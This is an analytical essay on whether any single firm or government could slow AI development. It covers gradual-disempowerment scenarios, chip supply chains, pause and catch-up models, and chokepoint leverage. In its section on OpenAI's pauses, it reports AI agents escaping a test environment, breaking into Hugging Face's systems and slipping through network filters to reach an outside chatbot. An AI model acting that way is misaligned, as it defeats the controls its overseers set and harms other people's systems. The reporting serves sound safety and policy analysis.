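# Whether one company or government could slow AI: chipmakers, cloud providers and United States export controls

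## Stories in which nobody could stop AI, and the industry behind them

Whether any single company or government could slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI) is disputed, partly because some forecasts describe AI ruining human prospects gradually, through ordinary commercial and political competition. In these forecasts, called diffuse failure stories, nobody plans the harm and no single event causes it. Many competitive decisions, each unremarkable when someone makes it, add up to a catastrophe, and anyone who declines to take part loses out to someone who carries on.

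By contrast, the industry that supplies AI hardware has few participants, and at one step it has only one. The forecasts' claims and the way AI chips are made help explain why that might matter.

### Three stories

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published *What failure looks like* in 2019. Its first part starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Machine learning improves a system by trial and error against a score, so it is much better at reducing reported crimes than at preventing crime, and better at raising someone's wealth on paper than their real control over resources. As these systems improve, Christiano expects them to outstrip human reasoning and to pull society toward whatever the scores reward. Companies chase profit and end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces chase low complaint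 numbers and end up hiding their own failures. For a while people spot such problems and patch the measures, until the patching also becomes too hard for them and passes to more machines with simple goals. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". (The essay's second part, on systems that seek influence and then break down suddenly, is a separate scenario.)

He writes that a few states might "really put on the brakes", but they would soon be poorer and militarily weaker than the rest. Large attempts to fix things run into "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". People may also never agree that things have gone wrong, because many of them really are getting richer and educated people disagree about whether the change is bad. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he added that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion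 automated employees, they have no other options, and the system they have built could stop them from reversing course.

Andrew Critch, who also works on AI risk, put a network of companies at the centre of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Researchers publish a new algorithm, and competing software firms turn it into a tool that can manage a business. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and other sectors begin to trade mostly with one another, and eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to persuade a court that anyone has suffered harm. By the time people are certain that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are well defended and everyone's basic needs depend on them. Farmland, drinking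 water and oxygen are then depleted. Critch tells several versions of the story, including one in which software replaces the engineers before the managers and another in which the banks automate too. The ending stays the same because he thinks competitive pressure will lead someone to carry out each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up.

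In Critch's stories, competition pushes both companies and countries to automate. Companies that automate too little "begin to fall behind". Countries with strict rules either loosen them or "fall behind in significance", while countries with looser rules boom. In one version, citizens ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments find no way to do it short of civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Critch suspects that aligning or closing one particular AI system or company "will not be enough to avert the process". He thinks the problem can be addressed by easing competitive pressure and building more cooperative arrangements.

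*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the longest of the three accounts. It observes that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, much of the pressure to treat people well disappears. The paper's precedent is the rentier state, which lives on oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens' consent. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would be in a similar position. People's loss of influence in one area then spreads to others, as when companies use their profits from automation to lobby for more of it. This can happen without any AI system plotting anything, even if each does exactly what its user asks. In the end, people can no longer command resources or influence events, and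 they may go extinct.

Kulveit and colleagues are also the most explicit about why nobody can abstain. A company that insists on strict human oversight is at a competitive disadvantage, perhaps a fatal one. A country that relies on humans for defence, economic development or regulation loses ground to countries that hand those jobs to machines. A private person who avoids AI is increasingly disadvantaged in social and cultural life, and in some areas may be unable to avoid it, much as most people cannot deal with a court without a lawyer. Those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Even a country that deliberately gives up the economic gains may only help to create a world where the most disempowered populations have the strongest economies. Kulveit and colleagues still say that intervention is possible today, though they know of no concrete and plausible plan and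 expect any limits on AI to need international coordination.

### Three kinds of pace

"Slowing AI" could mean slowing the growth of capability, compute or adoption. Capability is what the best models can do. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. Adoption is the use of those models by companies, governments and private people. The three can grow at different rates. A better algorithm may raise capability without any new chips, and a hospital may take years to adopt something that a model could already do.

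AI developers need compute for both training and inference. In training, a developer passes enormous quantities of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, either for users or for research. In 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used roughly half its compute for research and development and the rest to run inference for about a billion users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the hardware and progress of AI. In 2024 the research and development share was higher, and most of it went to experiments rather than final training runs. A shortage of chips could therefore lead to weaker models next year or fewer people using this year's models, depending on what the developer chose to cut.

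All three stories depend most heavily on adoption. Christiano's also requires AI to become capable enough for human reasoning to lose its influence. He thinks the problems are worse when progress is fast, but notes that very fast progress would leave less time for the broad deployment he describes. Critch's story requires one good algorithm at the start, which the companies using it then improve. He asks readers not to dwell on speed, because he thinks the same process can happen slowly or quickly. The story by Kulveit and colleagues requires machines that eventually outcompete people at almost everything, but this can happen in small steps, without any single transformative advance.

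Compute barely appears in these stories. Christiano's first part does not mention it. Kulveit and colleagues write that firms can copy an AI worker "at the cost of computing resources", which they count as an advantage over human staff, who take years to train. In Critch's fastest scenario, automated organisations obtain computing resources through deals with human companies, and no seller turns them down. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that such accounts share. For hardware, this means assuming that someone keeps making the machines that billions of automated workers run on.

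### From a design to a frontier model

One example is Nvidia's B300, an AI chip (or accelerator) specialised for the huge volumes of parallel arithmetic that training and inference require. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chip and has other companies manufacture it. Google, Amazon and AMD do much the same with their own chips, but Nvidia's products made up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide by late 2025, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Even at the design stage, Nvidia depends on suppliers of electronic design automation, the specialist software needed to lay out billions of transistors. Three firms hold 74% of that market, according to Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* puts the American share at 96%, based on data from about 2021.

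The finished design goes to a chip factory, or fab. The fab starts with a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, deposits a film of material on it, prints a pattern, etches away the unwanted material, and repeats the cycle until the circuits are complete. The printing step, called lithography, requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light for the finest patterns. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds EUV machines, which can weigh 165 tons each. ASML sells the machines to fab owners, who operate them, so it never handles a B300. Most of the tools for depositing and etching come from American and Japanese companies, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, as Lin describes.

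Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) owns the fab. It is the largest foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. It does most of this work in Taiwan, although it is investing in plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany. Samsung also makes leading-edge chips, and Intel is trying to build up a foundry business. TSMC cuts the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, from the wafer. It makes the die about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships.

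A logic die is of little use if data reaches it too slowly, so the B300 carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is ordinary memory silicon stacked several layers high and placed right beside the processor. Three companies make HBM in volume: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. HBM accounted for about two-thirds of leading designers' spending on chip components by the end of 2025, up from about half at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

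The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC, which joins them to the logic die in a step called advanced packaging. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the die and the stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very short, dense wiring that conventional packaging cannot match. Packaging happens about eight weeks before shipment. It was the scarcest step in late 2024 and early 2025, but TSMC then expanded its capacity, and memory became scarcer. Logic dies were easier to get because phone and personal computer chips use the same production lines, and an AI chip designer with enough money can outbid the phone and computer makers. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest American designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity but only about 12% of its advanced logic capacity.

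Contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron come next in the chain. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) takes their names from Nvidia's annual report. The finished hardware goes into a data centre alongside tens of thousands of similar chips. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. The owner is most likely a hyperscaler, one of the few companies with very large fleets of data centres. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

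Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are at the end of the chain. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to parent companies with their own computing hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist provider CoreWeave. OpenAI's data-centre power grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI estimates that the later figure is equivalent to roughly 1.7 million H100s, a 2022 Nvidia chip used as a common unit, and that Anthropic uses the equivalent of about 1.2 million.

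The Chinese technology company Huawei uses a separate manufacturing chain for its Ascend chips, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. It does so because of export controls, laws that forbid companies to send listed goods or technology abroad without a government licence. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023 with controls on their own chip industries, according to Clingendael's *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025). Governments have already intervened in the chip supply chain, but so far they have done so to hold back a rival country.

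Almost everyone in the three stories is a buyer or user of AI, at the far end of the supply chain. A manager who refuses to automate loses business to one who agrees, and a cautious country falls behind a reckless one. It is less obvious who would take ASML's business if ASML refused to sell. Clingendael, a Dutch institute for international relations, even concludes that the pace of AI hardware innovation depends on that one company. Akimitsu finds that markets grow more concentrated from the finished model back to its physical inputs, while public debate focuses mostly on the models. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how states might enforce an international agreement on AI, treats a halt to new chip production as feasible because so few plants and suppliers exist. That claim is about states acting together, whereas a company or government acting alone would face rivals, customers,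 shareholders and allies with reasons to work around it. The stories may have overlooked the few companies and governments that control key parts of the supply chain, or the same pressures may constrain them too.

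## The argument that no single actor can change course

The three stories rest on a common argument, which their authors never set out step by step. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A rival replaces whoever abstains. If one company or country stops building or using AI, another soon does the same work.
2. Whoever abstains loses its position. Its customers, money, staff and political access pass to rivals, and it can no longer influence what they do.
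3. No actor is large enough for its absence to matter.
4. So no actor could have changed the outcome.

Critch illustrates replacement with walkers who keep going to the restaurant when something distracts one of them. Kulveit and colleagues put more weight on losing position, and Christiano, who describes millions of optimizers, puts more on size. One of these premises can be true when another is false. A company might ruin itself by stopping and still delay everyone else for a year, or a small company might stop and survive without making any difference.

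### Who makes the argument

Employees of several frontier AI developers made this argument about their own industry in a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. They wrote that competition presses both companies and countries "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", meaning the speed-up they expect once AI systems take over AI research. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

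Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the petition's signatories. Willison (2026) reports a total of 1,324 by early August. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a count from the first day of 546 signatures from Anthropic (roughly a tenth of its staff), 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition as companies.

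Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had already made the case at greater length in June. The company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thinks a credible pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to take part, agree on conditions for starting and ending it, and have a way to check that nobody is training in secret. Checking is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. Anthropic concedes that one laboratory could pause immediately, but says this would mostly "change who the front-runner is".

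Governments use the same reasoning. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes United States Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

These statements are good evidence of what the people running AI companies believe, but weaker evidence that the belief is true. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the petition, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* says that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Neither statement goes as far as the argument's conclusion requires, which is that slowing down alone would achieve nothing. A chief executive is well placed to know how much a pause would harm the company, but has to guess how quickly a competitor would fill the gap.

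### How long a rival takes to catch up

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modelled that gap. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries, a leader and a follower, and asks what happens if the leader stops advancing. The follower's capability, $F_B$, grows at the rate

$$\dot{F}_B(t) = a_B\, e^{\gamma_B t}\, \frac{\phi(F_B(t))}{\phi(0)} + \delta \max\big(F(t) - F_B(t),\, 0\big)$$

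The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at a base speed, $a_B$, and rises as the follower adds compute (at the rate $\gamma_B$) and as its models become good enough to help with the research (the function $\phi$). The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that passes from the leader to the follower. $F$ is the leader's capability, and each month diffusion closes a fixed fraction, $\delta$, of the remaining gap, so it adds nothing when there is no gap.

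A leader that halts therefore stays ahead for longer than its original lead. At first the follower moves quickly, because there is plenty to copy. As it gets closer, diffusion fades and it has to rely on its own research. In a simplified version, where own research proceeds at a constant speed $a$ and the gap at the moment of the halt is $G_0$, the catch-up time is

$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln(1+u), \qquad u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}$$

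Here $u$ is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If $u$ is close to zero, a follower six months behind needs six months to catch up. If the follower does almost no research of its own, it takes a very long time to reach the leader's level.

In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, and diffusion supplies 81% of its initial progress. Gan didn't measure the 81%, but took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated the share that would make them consistent. In the simplified version, keeping the 12 months but changing the lag to four months raises the share to 94%, and a lag of eight months lowers it to 58%. Because the catch-up time is an input, the model can't be used as evidence that catching up takes a year. It shows how much the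 follower must depend on the leader if the forecasters' two numbers are right.

Anyone who accepts that dependence should doubt the replacement premise. In the example, when the leader halts, nobody moves the frontier forward for a year. Once the follower passes the leader, it has nobody to copy, and its research runs at about 13% of the speed the leader could have managed from the same point. The leader also doesn't have to halt completely. At full speed it devotes half its compute to capability research, but Gan calculates that about 0.86% would be enough to stay ahead. Near that minimum, the leader would take 47 months instead of 18 to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Its lead would shrink to almost nothing during that time, leaving it no time to react if anything went wrong.

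The result is much weaker for closely matched rivals. If the follower keeps up entirely through its own research, it catches a halted leader in 6.0 months. If it also has as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months. Two countries with equal capability have no gap to close, so either one takes the lead as soon as the other stops. Leading American laboratories are probably closer to this last case than to Gan's leader and follower, so the argument that a rival would take over is a better excuse for OpenAI or Anthropic than for the United States. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in late September President Trump rejected "putting on brakes" because the country was leading China "by a lot". In Gan's model, however, a large lead is what allows a country to halt temporarily without being overtaken.

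How much a pause by one country helps depends on whether the first country to build the most advanced AI also ends the danger from the other country's programme. Gan starts from a scenario in which it does, and in which an unrestrained race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months while safety research continues, the risk falls to 29%. If both countries pause for that long, it falls to 27%. If the first country to finish does not end the danger from the other's programme, the lone pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%.

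### Why a pause gets harder to hold

Data centres can keep growing during a pause in capability research. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months throughout, but that research capacity doubles only every year because extra chips bring diminishing returns. If both countries agree to pause and the follower later breaks the agreement in secret, it has the same gap to close as on the first day of the pause, but more chips to close it with.

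| Months into the pause when the follower starts cheating | Months it needs to catch the leader |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

An inspection system that takes ten months to detect a secret programme would be good enough on the agreement's first day, but a year later inspectors would find the programme only after the follower had overtaken the leader. To keep the agreement worthwhile, the two countries have to pay for more and more inspection, until it costs more than they gain from the agreement. Gan calls this limit the agreement's clock. With his illustrative costs and benefits, it runs out after 18.9 months, or after 10.9 months if compute doubles every three months instead of six.

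The timeline supports the developers' demand for verification and is a reason to prepare early. It does not show that pausing is pointless, since even at month 24 the follower needs almost six months to catch up.

### OpenAI's eleven-day pause

OpenAI has paused twice, which is close to a test of what happens when a leading developer stops. The first pause came in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic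 responded that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training environment found a gap in the network filters and used it to reach a public chatbot outside. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to the dates in its later account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on kept running, the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops. In late October, Reuters confirmed in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that training had restarted, now without internet access.

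None of these accounts reports a measured effect on a rival, such as the number of customers who moved to a competitor or research that a competitor finished sooner because OpenAI had stopped. A large effect would be unlikely, because eleven days is about 6% of a six-month lead, and at the starting speed in Gan's example a follower would close only about a twentieth of the gap in that time. Anthropic also slowed some of its work. 北京商报 reports that, after security incidents of its own, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. The newspaper connects these changes to Anthropic's incidents and not to OpenAI's decision, so its report is not evidence that restraint spreads from one company to another.

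The episode shows only that a frontier developer could voluntarily stop its most important work twice in three months, without a promise from its competitors, and remain a frontier developer. It kept selling its existing models throughout, which probably made the pause much easier. It was also fixing a security problem and did not intend to change the pace of the whole field. A year-long pause would test the argument properly.

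### What an abstainer loses

The second premise is about the abstainer's future influence. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, responds to the fear of losing a race. She suspects that people who worry about AI treat every pressure as either zero or unlimited, so they dismiss a delay that cannot last forever or a regulation that would miss one dangerous project. She argues that real pressures are finite and that people often resist large ones. Human cloning and the genetic modification of babies could have given some countries an advantage, yet many countries with different cultures have barely pursued them, and they did not need a treaty to hold back. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

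Valuable work can also go undone for years without a rival stepping in. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Bacterial disease was killing about 300,000 Americans a year, but no one seriously tried to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

These cases refute the general claim that profitable technology always goes ahead. They are less relevant to AI in 2026, when several companies with enormous budgets are already doing the same work. Most of them also involve a regulator or social norm that restrained everyone in a country, whereas the premise is about a single actor that stops while its competitors continue.

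Grace's other reply goes to the structure of the race. In an ordinary arms race each side does better by building weapons whatever the other side does, even though both would be better off if neither built any. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In her version, building costs one unit, and a side that builds alone takes ten units from the other. She then changes the rules so that if anyone builds, everyone loses ten units. In a third version this ruin happens only half the time. Working through her rules gives one player these average results:

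| | If the rival builds | If the rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | build −1, abstain −10 | build +9, abstain 0 |
| Certain ruin | build −11, abstain −10 | build −11, abstain 0 |
| 50% chance of ruin | build −6, abstain −10 | build −1, abstain 0 |

If building AI is certain to end in ruin, nobody gains by building it, even if a rival will. If the chance of ruin is 50%, each player's best choice is to do whatever the other does, so two players who trust each other can both stop. Grace concludes that it is far from obvious that AI is an arms race.

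The same payoffs also show that her reply depends on the size of the risk. If the chance of ruin is below 45%, building is always the better choice, and the third game turns back into the first. Most people who build AI put the risk lower than that. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5–10% chance that AI destroys humanity. A selfish player who believed that would race. The numbers in the game are invented, as she stresses, and extinction is surely worse than losing ten times the cost of a research programme, so the real threshold should be lower. But the mere possibility of extinction is not enough to show that a selfish player would stay out of the race.

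Her more detailed model is more persuasive because it lets an abstainer affect the winner. In it, a player faces a rival that puts everything into capability and nothing into safety, and the chance of outright doom is only 7%. If the player switches entirely to safety research, its chance of finishing first drops from 50% to zero, but half of the benefit of that research reaches the rival. Under these assumptions the player should still switch, because making the likely winner half as safe as it could be is better than an even chance of winning with no safety work done. Gan's figures are similar, at least in direction. In the version where the follower's programme stays dangerous to the end, a long pause by the leader leaves a 94% risk of catastrophe, but the risk falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety.

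A company can lose the lead and keep some influence if others use its work. An actor that stays in the race to have a say later cannot use its position to slow AI development if slowing down always destroys that position. The position may still be useful for other purposes, such as testing safety methods on the most capable models or shaping regulation.

### Whether small contributions count

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the excuse behind the first and third premises in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In one of his cases, a scientist considering a job developing chemical and biological weapons reasons that someone else will take it if he turns it down. Glover distinguishes this from the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to count.

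He does not think the first excuse always fails. If a substitute would do the same harm, refusing the job does not by itself save any victims. But a refusal can have side effects, such as encouraging others to refuse. Whether the excuse holds therefore depends on whether a substitute exists, how soon the substitute would start, how good the work would be, and who else would notice the refusal.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in 2026, saying he would not contribute to a race between OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic could hire another researcher, but that would not undo the public response his resignation prompted. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

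Glover tests the excuse that one person's contribution is too small to matter by imagining a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. A hundred bandits each steal one bowl, so each has plainly harmed someone. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers go just as hungry. Glover answers that the harm divides among the people who cause it. If it takes a hundred such acts to make a noticeable difference, each act is responsible for a hundredth of it.

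Glover's principle makes each bandit partly responsible for the stolen lunches, even though no ordinary bandit could have saved them alone. If one had stayed at home, every villager would have had one bean left instead of none. Applied to AI, the principle means that a company with a small share of the industry bears a small share of the responsibility for where the industry leads, even if the company could not have changed the direction. Whether it could have done so depends partly on the size of its share and partly on how easily others can make up the difference. A bandit who owned the only road to the village, for example, could have kept the others out.

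### Rivals and suppliers

All three premises are about actors that compete with one another. An actor can be replaced only if a competitor can do the same work, and it loses its position only if a competitor can take it. The claim about size holds only if there are many competitors of similar size, so that the rest can make up for the loss of any one. Where these conditions hold, the argument is fairly strong, at least over a year or more. But its conclusion covers every actor, including some that are not in the AI race.

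One exception to this argument is a company that is the only supplier to all the competitors. Anthropic can carry on training if OpenAI stops, and can perhaps rent the chips that OpenAI no longer needs. But if ASML stopped selling its lithography machines, no chipmaker could buy the same machine elsewhere, and the shortage would eventually reach OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alike. None of them would have to trust the others to slow down, and none would take the lead because another was more cautious. ASML would lose its income from the machines, but it would not lose its place to a rival unless someone built a substitute.

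Some of the people discussed above have noticed this but give it little attention. Grace's list of ways to slow AI includes reducing the available compute through "seller choices". Anthropic writes that the real limit on AI progress may prove to be chip fabrication or energy, and that once AI systems can improve themselves without human help, how fast they improve will depend on compute and how efficiently they use it. In Gan's model, compute grows at a fixed rate, and no company sells it. That growth shortens the time a cheating follower needs to catch up as a pause goes on. If the supply of new chips stopped during the pause, and algorithms did not improve in secret, the follower would need as long to catch up in the second year as in the first.

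Even a sole supplier may be unable to slow AI. Its customers may already have enough equipment to last for years, a competitor may learn to make the product, or its own government may order it to keep selling. Whether any of these applies depends on the particular supply chain and cannot be inferred from the argument about rivals.

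## What makes a chokepoint, and when it gives leverage

A chokepoint is a point in a supply chain that others must pass through, that few actors control, and that nobody can soon replace. The idea owes much to *Weaponized Interdependence*, an article by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). It argues against scholars who expected globalisation to create so many connections between countries that power would be spread thinly and nobody could cut anybody else off.

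Farrell and Newman describe the world economy as a network whose nodes are companies and places, with money, goods and information flowing between them. Newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most users, so a few nodes become hubs and carry most of the traffic. To replace a hub, a rival has to offer something better and persuade many users to switch at the same time.

A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also limit or penalise other people's use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. It needs both jurisdiction and suitable institutions at home to do either. For example, banks arrange international transfers through a messaging service called SWIFT, and the United States and its allies had the legal means to cut a country's banks off from it, as long as they agreed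 with one another. American companies are just as central to the internet, but in 2019 the American government had no institution that could order them to disconnect another state, so it could only collect information.

In the AI supply chain, companies own the hubs, and governments have authority over those companies. ASML could decline to sell a lithography machine, or a Dutch minister could refuse the export licence, but their reasons and the consequences they faced would differ. Farrell and Newman wrote mainly about the power of governments.

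*Challenges to Chokepoints*, by Dylan, a policy researcher who used to work at the UK AI Security Institute, gives three signs of a chokepoint in AI. It has few substitutes, it is hard for newcomers to make, and it is hard for engineers to get the same result by another method.

### Bottlenecks, market power, vetoes and structural power

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) treats chokepoints and bottlenecks together, as flows that a small number of actors control. Separating them is more useful for working out who could slow AI. A bottleneck is whichever input is scarcest at the moment, whether or not anyone controls it. Electricity is one example. Akimitsu reports that a typical new American power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, and that roughly 2,600 gigawatts of capacity are waiting in the queue. This delays data centres, but no company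 chose the delay or could end it. A chokepoint can also exist without a shortage. Chinese refineries processed most of the world's rare earths for years before their customers had trouble getting them.

Market power can mean two things. For Farrell and Newman it belongs to a country with so many customers that it can threaten to shut foreign sellers out. Economists usually mean a seller's ability to raise its price. Akimitsu shows why a chokepoint can be dangerous even when higher prices would hardly matter. If a product costs $C$ to make, and a maker uses a quantity $x_i$ of some input at price $p_i$, that input's share of the cost is

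$$\theta_i = \frac{p_i x_i}{C}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p_i} = \theta_i$$

The second equation means that a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by $\theta_i$ per cent. Suppose a metal accounts for 0.1% of the cost of a chip. If the metal's price rises tenfold and the chipmaker uses the same amount, the chip costs 0.9% more, which an AI company would barely notice. But if the chipmaker can't get the metal at all, it can't make the chip.

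A veto is a formal right to block a decision. It comes from a law, a treaty or a company's own rules, and applies only where they do. A government may be able to veto every decision made at a company's head office but have no control over the foreign factory that finishes the product.

Structural power is broader than any of these. Dylan defines it as "the power to decide how things shall be done", quoting the British scholar Susan Strange, whose work Farrell and Newman build on. It covers the designs, rules and dependencies that connect the steps in a chain, whereas a chokepoint is a single step. Dylan says the United States has this power over chips because American companies dominate chip design and supply something to almost every other stage. An actor in that position can respond to the closing of one chokepoint by closing several of its own.

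### The concentration index

Economists measure how few sellers a market has with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each seller's share of the market, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

$$\text{HHI} = 10{,}000 \times \sum_i s_i^2$$

A market with one seller scores 10,000, and one with ten equal sellers scores 1,000. Squaring the shares gives large sellers extra weight. In high-bandwidth memory, the leading company has about 57% of the market, which contributes $0.57^2 \times 10{,}000 = 3{,}249$. If the other two makers split the remaining 43% equally, each contributes about 462, and the total is 4,174, the figure Akimitsu gives. For advanced packaging, TSMC's 90% contributes 8,100. Akimitsu leaves out any remaining share that a source does not break down by company, so 8,100 is a minimum. A single competitor with the other 10% would raise the score to 8,200.

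Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture. Akimitsu's figures use 2025 market data, as of July 2026:

| Step | Largest shares | Index | Equivalent number of equal sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design tools | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
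| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

United States competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so every step in the table except cloud qualifies.

The index in the last column depends on whether it counts companies or countries, so it is not a simple ranking of who could slow AI. Akimitsu finds that the developers of frontier models score near 500 when counted as companies and above 5,000 when counted by country, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. The index for memory also rises when counted by country, to about 6,600 with the shares used above, because SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean. The count by country is the relevant one if the South Korean government, rather than the companies, makes the decision.

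The index also doesn't show how long a replacement would take. The score would be the same even if a competitor were going to open a factory next month. Akimitsu argues that a high score for these steps reflects a genuine bottleneck, because buyers have no substitute for any of them. That may well be true, but it is a fact about engineering that the score doesn't measure.

The index also doesn't measure how much a refusal would hurt the seller, or how others could retaliate. Rare-earth processing and advanced packaging both score 8,100, because China has 90% of the first and TSMC has 90% of the second. But China is a nuclear-armed state that can restrict exports by decree, while TSMC is a company with shareholders, on an island that China claims. Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee much leverage. The former American officials Dylan interviewed about their lithography talks with the Netherlands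 never mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason to hold back.

### A test for leverage

Unilateral leverage over AI is an actor's ability to change its pace by its own choice, after everyone else has responded, at a cost the actor can bear. An actor has it if five things are true:

1. Nobody can find a substitute within the period that matters.
2. The target loses more than the actor does.
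3. The actor can withstand retaliation.
4. The effect arrives in time.
5. The actor is legally and politically free to decide.

Dylan proposed the conditions on substitutes, losses and retaliation for medium-sized countries dealing with the United States or China. Retaliation can come within the same supply chain, as when a government withholds parts the actor needs, or from another area, such as finance or military protection. The condition on legal and political freedom extends Farrell and Newman's point about institutions to companies, which governments may order to keep selling.

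Timing is a separate condition because customers hold stocks and own equipment that keeps working after an embargo begins. If an embargo takes two years to reduce the supply of chips, and customers need three years to build a replacement, the shortage lasts one year. It starts too late to help an AI developer worried about the next 18 months.

The test needs some adjustment for an actor that wants to slow AI, because most writing on chokepoints is about bargaining. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. A government that is bargaining restores supply once the other side gives in. An actor that wants fewer AI chips needs no concession, because the shortage itself achieves its goal. It can therefore accept losing more than the target does, provided the loss is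 bearable. But it has to keep the chokepoint closed much longer, which gives everyone else more time and more reason to get around it.

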